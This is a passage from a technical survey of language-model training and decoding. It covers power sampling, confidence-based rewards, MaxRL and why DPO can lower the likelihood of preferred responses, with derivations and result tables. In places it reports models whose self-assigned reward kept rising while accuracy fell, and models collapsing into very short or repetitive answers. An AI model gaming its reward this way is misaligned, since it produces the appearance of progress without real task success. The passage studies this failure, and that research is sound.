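| Phi-3.5-mini, ordinary sampling | 40.0% | 21.3% | 27.3% | 14.8% |
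| Phi-3.5-mini, low temperature | 47.8% | 58.5% | 29.3% | 18.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, power sampling | 50.8% | 73.2% | 36.4% | 17.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GRPO | 40.6% | 13.4% | 35.9% | 16.7% |

For the Qwen model, power sampling came within 4 points of GRPO on mathematics and beat it on coding. Its samples also stayed more varied, and it did better than GRPO when Karan and Du counted a mathematics problem as solved if any of several samples was correct.

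However, lowering the temperature alone gained this model 19.4 points on mathematics, compared with 25.2 for power sampling. Power sampling's large lead over GRPO in coding with Phi is also misleading, because GRPO had made Phi worse at coding. Phi's starting coding score of 21.3% looks low, since *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) reports 51.8% for the same model with ordinary sampling. On general requests, which have no checkable answer, the gains were small, and Phi did slightly better with a low temperature than with power sampling.

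The improvement doesn't depend on Karan and Du's Metropolis-Hastings algorithm. Azizi and colleagues extend many candidate responses in parallel, periodically replacing those that fit the power distribution poorly with copies of those that fit it well. With Qwen2.5-7B, their method took 1.6 times as long as ordinary sampling and scored 71.5% on MATH500, while Metropolis-Hastings took 28 times as long as ordinary sampling and scored 70.6%.

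A possible reason for these gains is that models are less certain when they answer incorrectly. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, found that incorrect responses tended to have higher total entropy, which is the model's uncertainty about each next token, summed over the response. Most of the uncertainty came from a small number of tokens. But they pooled responses to different problems, so the pattern may arise partly because models are less certain on hard problems. Sharpening helps only if correct responses tend to be more probable than incorrect responses to the same problem.

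### When sharpening raises accuracy

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, state this condition exactly. For a single problem, let $s(y) = \log p(y \mid x)$, and let $r(y)$ be 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. The accuracy of a sample from the power distribution is

$$P(\alpha) = \sum_y r(y)\, \pi_\alpha(y), \qquad \pi_\alpha(y) = \frac{e^{\alpha s(y)}}{Z_\alpha}, \qquad Z_\alpha = \sum_y e^{\alpha s(y)}$$

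The derivative of $\log Z_\alpha$ with respect to $\alpha$ is the average of $s$ under $\pi_\alpha$, so

$$\frac{d\pi_\alpha(y)}{d\alpha} = \pi_\alpha(y)\big(s(y) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\alpha}[s]\big)$$

A response therefore gains probability if its log-likelihood is above the current average. Multiplying by $r(y)$ and summing over all responses gives

$$\frac{dP}{d\alpha} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\alpha}[r\,s] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\alpha}[r]\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\alpha}[s] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\alpha}(r, s)$$

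The rate at which accuracy changes is the covariance between correctness and log-likelihood. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, had proved the same identity a few months earlier. Because $r$ is either 0 or 1, it simplifies to

$$\frac{dP}{d\alpha} = P(1-P)\,(\mu_C - \mu_I)$$

where $\mu_C$ and $\mu_I$ are the average log-likelihoods of correct and incorrect responses under $\pi_\alpha$. More sharpening helps when $\mu_C$ is higher and hurts when $\mu_I$ is higher.

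As $\alpha$ grows, the averages $\mu_C$ and $\mu_I$ approach the log-likelihoods of the most probable correct response and the most probable incorrect response, respectively. Accuracy approaches 1 if the most probable response overall is correct and 0 if it is incorrect, assuming no tie for first place.

Three invented problems show how differently accuracy can respond to sharpening:

| Responses and their probabilities | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 2$ | $\alpha = 4$ | Limit |
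|---|---|---|---|---|
| One correct at 0.40, ten wrong at 0.06 each | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Eight correct at 0.08 each, one wrong at 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Three correct at 0.10 each, one wrong at 0.15, fifty-five wrong at 0.01 each | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0 |

In the first problem, the model usually answers incorrectly, but its errors are all different and sharpening makes them less likely. At $\alpha = 1$, the identity gives a slope of $0.40 \times 0.60 \times \ln(0.40/0.06)$, or about 0.46. In the second, the model is usually right but splits its probability among eight ways of writing the solution, much as translation models split theirs among valid translations. The slope at $\alpha = 1$ is $0.64 \times 0.36 \times \ln(0.08/0.36)$, or about −0.35. In the third, mild sharpening removes the many improbable errors, but stronger sharpening shifts most of the probability to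 the one probable error.

Tomihari and Sato tested the identity by assigning responses to MATH500 problems artificial rewards that correlated with log-likelihood to different degrees. The gain in reward from power sampling grew roughly in line with the covariance. In a model with random weights, power sampling raised the likelihood of the outputs, but accuracy stayed at zero.

Real problems also differ in how much sharpening they need. Xiao and colleagues ran Karan and Du's sampler on 20 MATH500 problems with $\alpha$ set to 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. One problem did best at 16, another reached perfect accuracy at 2, and others peaked in between. Average accuracy was 0.13 lower with $\alpha = 2$ for every problem than with the best setting for each, and 0.17 lower with $\alpha = 4$. Some of that loss is probably noise, because the highest of five noisy estimates tends to be too high. Karan and Du's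 overall best value of 4 can therefore be a poor choice for an individual problem.

Xiao and colleagues then adjusted $\alpha$ separately for each problem. Their method has no answer key, so it uses agreement between samples as a substitute for correctness. It raises $\alpha$ if the more probable responses tend to agree with the other samples, and lowers it if they tend not to. The method scored 81.4% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, against 74.8% for power sampling at $\alpha = 4$. But it chose its final answer by a vote among up to 12 responses, so voting may account for part of the gain.

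Sharpening can make voting less accurate while making each individual sample more likely to be correct. In the third invented problem, suppose that the three correct responses reach the same answer and that every incorrect response reaches a different one. At $\alpha = 1$, the correct answer has a probability of 0.30 and its strongest rival 0.15, so a vote among many samples picks the correct answer. At $\alpha = 4$, the correct answer's probability rises to 0.37, but the rival's rises to 0.63, so the vote picks the wrong answer.

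In *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) compared votes among eight responses with and without sharpening at $\alpha = 4$, using three models on three benchmarks. Sharpening lowered accuracy in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 18.5 percentage points. In one that they examined closely, sharpening raised the total probability of correct responses but raised the probability of the strongest wrong answer by more.

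### Samplers that miss their target

These experiments don't show that the power distribution itself is a good target, because the samplers may not reach it. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that the samplers generally don't reach it. At high values of $\alpha$, the Metropolis-Hastings sampler accepted almost only changes that raised likelihood and then got stuck. Azizi and colleagues' sampler started with 64 candidates, but by the end there were only six distinct beginnings among them. The likelihoods of its outputs also hardly depended on $\alpha$.

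Talwar and colleagues then tried a simpler method that isn't designed to match the power distribution. It generates 16 responses in parallel at a low temperature and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most probable and copies them. For Qwen2.5-7B without instruction tuning, this scored 70.0% on MATH500, compared with 70.6% for Azizi and colleagues' sampler and 63.1% for a low temperature alone. On GPQA, it did worse than a low temperature alone for all three models they tested.

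Adjusting for length also mattered. Choosing the finished response with the highest average log-likelihood per token scored 67.2% on MATH500, while choosing the one with the highest total log-likelihood scored 62.6%, slightly below sampling at a low temperature with no selection.

Much of the benefit of power sampling seems to come from choosing the more probable of a limited number of plausible responses. This fits Ott and colleagues' finding that likelihood helps in choosing a translation until the search becomes too extensive.

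Talwar and colleagues also trained models to match the power distribution directly, to find out what happens closer to it. With $\alpha = 4$, Qwen2.5-7B without instruction tuning collapsed into responses that were too short. The samplers had avoided this because they never got close enough to the power distribution, just as beam search with a beam of 10 avoided empty translations because it failed to find the most probable output.

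A rare failure can quickly come to make up most samples as $\alpha$ increases. Suppose a model stops early and gives the same useless response once in a million samples, and otherwise spreads its probability evenly over a trillion correct solutions. At $\alpha = 2$, half of all samples would be the useless response. At $\alpha = 4$, it would be about a trillion times as probable as all the correct solutions combined.

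The same training worked well on the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B. The trained model scored 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA, compared with 75.4% and 35.1% for low-temperature sampling, and beat every sampler Talwar and colleagues tried on that model. They suggest that instruction tuning had made the model more reliable at producing responses of a suitable length. The trained Phi-3.5-mini scored 43.6% on MATH500, below the 46.6% from Azizi and colleagues' sampler.

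### Training towards the sharpened distribution

Training of this kind has the same form as RLHF, with the log-likelihood under the frozen reference model as the reward. As with annotators' bias towards familiar text, the exact solution raises the reference model's probabilities to a power, here giving the power distribution with $\alpha = 1 + 1/\beta$. A penalty weight of $\beta = 1/3$ therefore gives $\alpha = 4$.

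Tomihari and Sato used a simpler training method. They ran Karan and Du's power sampler on 500 mathematics problems and fine-tuned the same model on the outputs, without checking whether the answers were correct. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 50.8% to 64.3% with ordinary sampling. At a temperature of 0.25, it rose from 68.3% to 72.2%, about the same as the 71.4% that power sampling achieved without training. This method needs the compute-heavy power sampling only once, to make the training data.

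Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues instead trained the model on responses that it wrote during training. The model writes 16 candidates at a time, and a frozen copy of its original version scores them. Training then raises the likelihood of each candidate in proportion to a weight based on the sharpened distribution. The method uses questions but no answers. Its results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B were:

| | MATH500 | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
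|---|---|---|
| Before training, ordinary sampling | 50.3% | 59.3% |
| After training, ordinary sampling | 73.3% | 86.5% |
| Before training, temperature 0.25 | 70.1% | 76.1% |
| After training, temperature 0.25 | 78.5% | 91.1% |

The gains of 8.4 and 15.0 points at a temperature of 0.25 are the fairer measure, since anyone can lower the temperature without training. The model also got better at coding, although it was trained only on mathematics.

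Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B-Base with their method and with GRPO for the same number of steps. Their method scored about 4 points higher on both MATH500 and GSM8K, but each difference was less than two standard errors and both training runs were small. In 39% of GRPO's groups, every response received the same reward, so those groups provided no training signal.

These models did not fully match the power distribution either. In a smaller Qwen model, training towards $\alpha = 4$ changed the token probabilities about as much as an exponent of 2.02 would. The method also includes a correction that keeps responses from gaining weight by ending early. This correction, which the power distribution lacks, may be why these models avoided the collapse that Talwar and colleagues saw.

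Results varied between model families. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which gained almost nothing from a lower temperature, lost 4.75 points on MATH500 when trained on the sharpened weights alone. It improved by about 3 points when the loss also kept its token probabilities close to those of the original model at a low temperature. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues warn that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which much of this research uses, improves under many training signals, including rewards unrelated to correctness.

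### Confidence as a reward

In the training methods above, a frozen model supplies the likelihoods. Other methods reward a model for its own current confidence, so the reward changes as the model learns. If the reward is the log-likelihood under the model being trained, the KL-penalised objective becomes

$$(1-\beta)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)]$$

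When $\beta$ is less than 1, both terms are highest if the model puts all its probability on the reference model's mode. Developers often set $\beta$ much lower, as with the 0.04 in Xiao and colleagues' GRPO experiments. Unless training stops early, this reward therefore pushes a model towards the single output that translation researchers warn about.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested several confidence rewards, and a reward for agreeing with the majority of the model's own answers, on mathematics problems with Qwen3-1.7B-Base. At first, the majority reward worked about as well as training on the correct answers, but later the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Performance eventually declined in nearly every setting they tried, and even the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

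Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers. He et al. suggest that averaging over tokens would probably reduce this problem, but when they tested average log-probability as a reward, the model ended up repeating itself. Exact search in translation and beam search with GPT-2 had already produced much the same two failures, so these failures can arise when a model trains on its own likelihood as well as during search.

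He and colleagues also trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, using average log-probability as the reward. Training changed whether the greedy answer was correct on only three problems, with two going from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. On the other 22, the model became more confident in its initial answer, whether or not it was correct.

Confidence rewards can still be useful on small datasets, where the model tends not to collapse. In one test, He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of six problems for which the highest-reward response was usually wrong. The model still learned to solve two other problems that it had previously got wrong. Those two were favourable cases, however, because they were the same two on which the model had improved when it trained on them directly.

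## Searching by likelihood and training on likelihood are different operations

Searching for the most probable output means comparing the outputs of a fixed model, while training on likelihood changes the model to make given responses more probable. The translation results are about search, so they don't show that a model writes worse responses after training makes good ones more probable. That can happen, but for reasons that have little to do with the most probable output.

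### Fitting good data

Suppose the good responses to a prompt follow a distribution $q$, such as the answers that a large group of experts would write. Maximum likelihood training raises the average of $\log p(y)$ over responses drawn from $q$, where $p$ is the model's distribution for that prompt. The negative of that average splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[-\log p(y)\big] = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

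The entropy $H(q)$ doesn't depend on the model, so maximising likelihood is the same as minimising the KL divergence from the data to the model. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) starts from this standard result. This KL divergence averages over the data, whereas the KL penalty in RLHF averages over the model's own samples.

If all the responses in $q$ are good, a small divergence guarantees that most samples are good. Let $G$ be the set of responses that $q$ can produce. By Jensen's inequality,

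$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right] \ge -\log \sum_{y \in G} q(y)\,\frac{p(y)}{q(y)} = -\log p(G)$$

The chance of a good sample, $p(G)$, is therefore at least $e^{-\mathrm{KL}}$. With a divergence of 0.01, at least 99% of samples are good.

This bound does not guarantee a good mode. The earlier model gives 1% of its probability to the empty output and spreads the rest evenly over 1,000 good translations. If $q$ is spread evenly over the same translations, the divergence is $-\log 0.99$, or about 0.01, so the fit is nearly perfect even though the mode is the empty output. Eikema and Aziz saw much the same pattern in real translation models.

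The guarantee weakens as responses get longer, because the divergence adds up over tokens. An average divergence of 0.01 per token comes to 3 over 300 tokens, and the bound then guarantees only that at least 5% of samples are good. The true share may be much higher, but a good fit per token no longer ensures that it is.

### Raising the likelihood of a model's own good samples

Reinforcement learning also works by raising likelihoods. For a single prompt, the expected reward is $J(\theta) = \sum_y p_\theta(y)\, r(y)$. Since $\nabla p_\theta = p_\theta \nabla \log p_\theta$, its gradient is

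$$\nabla J = \sum_y r(y)\, \nabla p_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[r(y)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y)\big]$$

This is the policy gradient. To estimate it, we sample responses from the model, compute the gradient of each one's log-likelihood, multiply each gradient by its response's reward, and average the results. A small enough step along the exact gradient increases expected reward. If good responses have a reward of 1 and bad ones 0, this amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the model's own good samples, with new samples drawn after every step.

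In the earlier example with four responses, A and B are good, C is mediocre and D is useless. If each response has its own adjustable score, one gradient step of size 1 moves A and B from 0.30 to about 0.32 each, C from 0.30 to 0.27 and D from 0.10 to 0.09. Expected quality rises from 0.75 to 0.77. C loses probability despite its positive reward because its reward is below the average.

Raising the likelihood of a model's own samples achieves nothing on average when every sample has the same reward. If that reward is 1, the expected gradient is $\nabla \sum_y p_\theta(y)$, which is zero because the probabilities sum to 1. Swamy and colleagues use this to analyse SPIN, a method that raises the likelihood of human-written examples and lowers that of the model's own samples. In a linear version of SPIN, lowering the likelihood of the model's samples has no effect on average, which leaves ordinary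 supervised fine-tuning. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about a simplified form of DPO in which the preferred responses stay fixed and the model keeps generating new dispreferred ones.

### One good response or any good response

Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 good answers a probability of 0.0009, so 90% of its samples are good. Doubling the probability of one answer raises its log-likelihood by 0.69, which would look like clear progress on a training curve. But it adds at most 0.09 percentage points to the success rate, and nothing if the extra probability comes from the other good answers. Raising all 1,000 probabilities by 10% increases each log-likelihood by only 0.095 but raises the success rate to 99%.

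The relevant likelihood is the total probability of all good responses. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar, Zeng et al., 2026) introduces MaxRL, a training method built around this quantity for problems with checkable answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average success rate $P$ over a set of problems, while maximum likelihood would maximise the average of $\log P$. Because $\nabla \log P = \nabla P / P$, maximum likelihood puts far more weight on problems the model rarely solves.

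The gradient for one problem is also easy to estimate:

$$\nabla \log P = \frac{1}{P} \sum_{y \in G} p_\theta(y)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla \log p_\theta(y) \,\big|\, y \in G\big]$$

MaxRL's update is the average of the directions that raise the log-likelihood of each correct sample. If $K$ out of $N$ samples are correct, MaxRL adds up their directions and divides by $K$, while ordinary reinforcement learning divides the same sum by $N$.

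With few samples, MaxRL only approximates maximum likelihood, because it learns nothing from a problem when every sample is wrong. The logarithm has the expansion

$$\log P = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-P)^k}{k}$$

where $(1-P)^k$ is the chance that $k$ samples all fail. Ordinary reinforcement learning optimises only the first term. Dividing by $K$ optimises the first $N$ terms, so drawing more samples brings the objective itself closer to maximum likelihood, as well as making the gradient less noisy. The table shows how much weight each method gives to improving the success rate on a problem, according to the formulas that Tajwar and colleagues derive.

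| Current success rate | Ordinary reinforcement learning | GRPO | MaxRL with 16 terms | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10.1 | 14.9 | 100 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 99% | 1 | 10.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

GRPO also favours hard problems, but it gives just as much weight to problems that the model almost always solves.

Tajwar and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 samples per problem. On four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO in single-sample accuracy. In seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the MaxRL model was more likely than both the GRPO model and the original model to produce at least one correct answer in many samples. If a program could pick out the correct answers, the MaxRL models needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than the GRPO models to get the same result.

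In a test with little data, a model with 360 million parameters trained for up to 50 passes through school math problems. GRPO reached its best single-sample accuracy after about 10 passes, while its success over many samples fell well below the original model's. MaxRL improved more slowly but overtook GRPO after about 30 passes.

These models are small, and the method only handles rewards of 0 or 1, so it doesn't extend directly to general chat. *RL2ML* (2026) also proposes objectives between expected reward and maximum likelihood. But for problems with a clear right answer, the results suggest that likelihood can be a better target than expected reward, as long as it covers every correct response.

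### Responses from other writers, and too few of them

The first guarantee above requires a model that closely fits a whole distribution of good responses, and the second requires the model's own samples, but alignment datasets often provide neither.

Training on responses written by people or other models can go toward raising the probability of text that the model would almost never produce. Raising a response's probability from $10^{-60}$ to $10^{-50}$ greatly increases its log-likelihood, but by itself has no visible effect on samples. In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao and colleagues compared fine-tuning a model on other models' summaries of Reddit posts with fine-tuning it on its own. They started with a fine-tuned model whose summaries beat human-written references 45.0% of the time, as judged by a ranking model trained on human preferences. Further fine-tuning on summaries that people had preferred,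 written by other models, raised this to 51.7%, while fine-tuning on the best of eight summaries by the model itself raised it to 65.4%.

The comparison overstates the advantage of the model's own text, because the same ranking model chose the best summaries and graded the results. The preferred summary in a pair can also be poor if the other was worse. Fine-tuning on the model's own best summaries raised the average quality rating from people only from 3.10 to 3.32.

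Training on only one response per prompt causes a different problem, because the perfect fit gives that response a probability of 1. *BRIO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) points out that a summarisation model with zero training loss would give no probability to any other summary, however good. In practice, models generalise across prompts and developers stop training early, so the result is rarely so extreme. But continuing to raise the likelihood of the given responses moves the model towards that extreme.

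Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on repeated sampling in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 12,000 competition mathematics problems with known answers, training it to answer without showing any reasoning. The table shows how often at least one sample was correct on 500 other problems.

| Passes through the data | 1 sample | 16 samples | 256 samples | About 4,000 samples |
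|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

Single samples kept getting better while large sets of samples got worse. This can happen if, for example, one model always solves the first of two problems and never solves the second, so it scores 50% however many samples it draws. Another model gives the correct answer to each problem a probability of 0.1, so it scores 10% with one sample but 99.5% with 50.

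The real model moved towards the first pattern. With each pass it became more confident in its greedy answers to the test problems, but only a small fraction of its confident answers were correct. Easy training examples seemed to contribute most to this. By late in the first pass, training on the easiest problems was already worsening results with 256 samples.

These problems usually have just one correct final answer, so the likelihood of the given answer was nearly the same as the likelihood of any correct answer. The damage must therefore come mainly from overfitting a limited dataset. It was milder when the model also learned to write out its reasoning. In that case, success with 64 samples rose from 51.2% after the first pass to 61.7% after the third, then fell slightly to 60.9% after the fifth.

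Chen and colleagues reduced the problem by training directly for success over $N$ samples. For an answer with probability $p$, their loss is

$$-\log\big(1 - (1-p)^N\big)$$

It has almost no effect on an answer once $p$ is well above $1/N$. With $N = 256$, an answer with probability 0.001 gets 88% of the push that ordinary fine-tuning would give it, one with probability 0.01 gets 21%, and one with probability 0.05 gets practically none. With written reasoning and $N = 64$, success over 64 samples after five passes was 64.3% instead of 60.9%, but single-sample accuracy was 7.8% instead of 9.9%.

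*Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) fine-tunes a model on verified solutions by a stronger model, favouring those to which the model being trained assigns low probability. It also suppresses errors to which that model assigns high probability.

A correct answer among hundreds of samples is only useful if something can identify it. For a chat user who reads one response, the first column of the table matters most, and its results improved with every pass.

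### Training the order of likelihoods

A third operation trains the model to assign higher likelihoods to better responses than to worse ones. Ordinary maximum likelihood training doesn't do this directly. In *BRIO*, Liu and colleagues had BART, a summarisation model, write two summaries of each article. BART gave the higher likelihood to the summary that shared more words with the human-written one only 54.8% of the time, barely better than chance.

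They then had the model write candidate summaries, ranked them by overlap, and trained it to give them length-normalised likelihoods in the same order. Accuracy rose to 79.6%. But a model trained only on the order could no longer write summaries, since nothing kept its individual token predictions sensible. They fixed this by combining the ranking loss with ordinary maximum likelihood training.

Zhao and colleagues named this kind of training sequence likelihood calibration. Their best loss for a better candidate $y_+$ and a worse one $y_-$ was

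$$\max\big(0,\; \delta - \log p_\theta(y_+ \mid x) + \log p_\theta(y_- \mid x)\big)$$

The loss is zero once the better candidate leads by at least $\delta$. An additional term kept the model close to its fine-tuned state. Unlike in *BRIO*, this term was not essential, since about 85% of the improvement remained without it. The ranking loss improved summaries by 4.3%, compared with 3.5% for a loss that maximised the candidates' expected similarity to the reference, so ranking the candidates correctly was at least as useful as optimising their similarity scores directly.

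The calibrated models no longer needed a carefully chosen beam size. They kept improving up to 20 candidates, the most the team tested, and repeated phrases much less often. The searches that ruined translations were far wider, so the experiment doesn't show whether calibration fixes the model's single most likely output.

*SLiC-HF* applied the same ranking loss to preference training. Win rates against the reference summaries, again judged by the ranking model, rose to 86.2% with pairs of the model's own summaries and 82.9% with pairs from other models. With pairs from other models, the loss fell as expected but the summaries kept getting longer, and Zhao and colleagues had to use the ranking model to choose when to stop. In a human comparison of four sources, people chose the calibrated model's summary as the best 73% of the time, and that of the model fine-tuned on its own best summaries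 only 5% of the time.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, showed that DPO is closely related to SLiC. Both use the difference between two responses' log-likelihoods to predict which one people prefer. DPO uses logistic regression and measures the likelihoods relative to the reference model, while SLiC is almost the same as a support vector machine, a classifier that stops adjusting once examples are clearly separated.

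### The likelihood of the labels

DPO is a maximum likelihood method, but it maximises the likelihood of the annotators' choices under the Bradley-Terry formula, not that of the preferred responses.

RLHF begins by fitting its reward model to the same choices, also by maximum likelihood. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods then reach the same solution under ideal conditions, mainly that the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of reward functions and that training finds the exact optimum. Sampling responses from the model adds no new information about what people prefer, so in theory it should not help.

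In practice, online training beat offline training when Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO for both, so only the training data differed. The offline version used the original human-labelled pairs. For the online version, they sampled 25 summaries per post from the model, ranked them with a reward model trained on the human-labelled pairs, and used the best and worst as a new pair. The online version's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was about 10 to 12 points higher, whatever the size of the preference dataset. Nearly tripling the number of posts used for online training hardly helped, so the advantage doesn't seem to come from the amount of data.

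They think the reason is that judging a summary is easier than writing one. A reward model can then learn a fairly simple rule from limited data, and online training only has to search among language models that do well by some simple rule. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the language model picked the best of several summaries nearly as well as a reward model of the same size did.

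They also tested two tasks where judging should be about as hard as writing. With two-word summaries, online training gained only about 1 point. When quality was measured by word overlap with a human summary that the model couldn't see, online training gained nothing. The first result could also be explained by coverage, since a fixed dataset covers a much larger share of all possible two-word summaries than of full-length ones.

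Liu and colleagues had offered a statistical reason to train on pairs close to the model's own output. They want to estimate the optimal policy for the KL-penalised objective, and the best data for this would be pairs sampled from that policy. They approximate such samples by drawing candidates from the fine-tuned model and accepting each with probability $\exp\big((r - r_{\max})/\beta\big)$, where $r$ is its reward and $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward among the remaining candidates. With $\beta = 0.5$, a candidate whose reward is 1 below the highest has a 14% chance of acceptance. Human raters preferred the responses of models trained on the resulting pairs to those of models trained with DPO or SLiC.

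In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) examine whether training objectives improve win rate. Like expected reward, win rate is an average over responses that the model generates, so a policy gradient can raise it directly. They prove that improving the loss used in DPO or in fine-tuning on preferred responses does not guarantee a higher win rate. But in their experiments, methods that optimise win rate directly did worse than the theory suggests because they are hard to optimise, so a guarantee about the objective is not enough to make a method the better choice.

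### Probability outside the dataset

A preference dataset contains only a few of the possible responses to each prompt, and the DPO loss depends only on those. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a model has the lowest possible loss, scaling down the probabilities of all the responses in the dataset by the same factor leaves the loss unchanged, however the freed probability is distributed among other responses.

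Suppose the four-response example has only one preference pair, with A preferred to D. A model that gives A 0.40 and D 0.05 has the same loss as one that gives A 0.04 and D 0.005. The second model has a probability of 0.955 left for other responses, which could go to B, which is excellent, or to text that nobody has rated. The KL-penalised objective of RLHF does constrain where that probability goes, because it averages over everything the model might generate.

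Knowing that A became more likely is also not enough to tell whether expected quality rose. The earlier move to "more A, much less B" lowered expected quality, but the same increase in A's probability would raise it from 0.75 to 0.79 if the probabilities of the other three responses fell proportionally.

Pan and colleagues prove that if training could adjust each response separately, a step of DPO would not change the likelihood of a good response that is missing from the dataset. In a neural network, however, the same parameters affect all responses. When Kim and colleagues took one training step on a single pair, the likelihood of unrelated responses hardly changed, but a response similar in meaning to the preferred one became noticeably more likely.

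## Why preference training can lower the likelihood of preferred responses

Because all responses share the same parameters, training can also make the preferred response less likely, even though every DPO step includes a component that raises its likelihood. Many teams have observed this. The form of the loss allows the drop but doesn't explain why it occurs.

### Only the margin counts

Because the DPO loss depends only on the margin, it can improve equally whether the preferred response rises or falls. In this invented case, $\beta$ is 0.1:

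| | Log-likelihood of preferred | Log-likelihood of dispreferred | Margin | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −50 | −52 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Both fall | −60 | −90 | 28 | 0.06 |
| Preferred rises, dispreferred falls | −40 | −70 | 28 | 0.06 |

The two trained models have exactly the same loss, but compared with the start of training, the preferred response is about 22,000 times less probable in one and 22,000 times more probable in the other.

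The DPO loss can reach zero while the preferred response stays improbable. In an example from *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025), a model has zero loss when it gives the preferred response a probability of 0.2, the dispreferred response 0 and a third response 0.8.

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, argue that the loss favours lowering the probability of the dispreferred response. They consider a reference model that gives the preferred response a probability of 0.4 and the dispreferred one 0.1. Raising the preferred response's probability to 1 adds only 0.92 to the margin, whereas lowering the dispreferred response's probability towards 0 can increase it without limit. The argument is weaker for real responses, which are so improbable at the start that their log-likelihoods can rise a lot.

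### How pushing one response down can lower the other

Let $g_w$ be the gradient of the preferred response's log-likelihood, which is the direction in which to change the parameters to raise it fastest, and let $g_l$ be the same for the dispreferred response. A DPO step on one pair moves the parameters along $g_w - g_l$. For a small step, the log-likelihoods change in proportion to

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \propto \|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l \rangle, \qquad \Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \propto \langle g_w, g_l \rangle - \|g_l\|^2$$

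The inner product $\langle g_w, g_l \rangle$ multiplies the matching components of the two vectors and adds up the results, so it is large when both vectors are long and point in similar directions. Subtracting the second change from the first gives $\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is positive whenever the two vectors differ, so the margin grows even when the preferred response becomes less likely.

Suppose $g_w = (1, 0)$ and $g_l = (2, 1)$. The log-likelihood of the preferred response changes by $1 - 2 = -1$ and that of the dispreferred one by $2 - 5 = -3$, so both fall and the margin grows by 2. In general, the preferred response becomes less likely when the component of $g_l$ along $g_w$ is longer than $g_w$. This requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and the dispreferred response to have the longer one.

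Preference datasets contain many pairs in which the two responses have similar gradients. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) examined UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which several language models answered each prompt and GPT-4 judged the answers. For a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, the inner product of the two responses' gradients was positive for 71.4% of the test pairs. Some pairs contain nearly identical responses. In one, the preferred response is "Dan, the protagonist, got a coke out of the cooler" and the dispreferred one is "Dan got coke out of the cooler". In another, both responses are "Female."

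A positive inner product only weakens the upward push on the preferred response's likelihood. Whether that likelihood falls depends on the sizes of the gradients and the other pairs in the dataset.

### Displacement in one-token answers

Razin and colleagues measure likelihood displacement by the average log-likelihood of the preferred responses across a whole dataset. They call the displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, for example because they mean the same thing, and catastrophic if they are substantially worse.

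The researchers first looked for this drop in likelihood in the simplest possible setting. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in a single token whether it agreed. They fine-tuned three models on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on a single prompt per run. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

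| Model | Training pair | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
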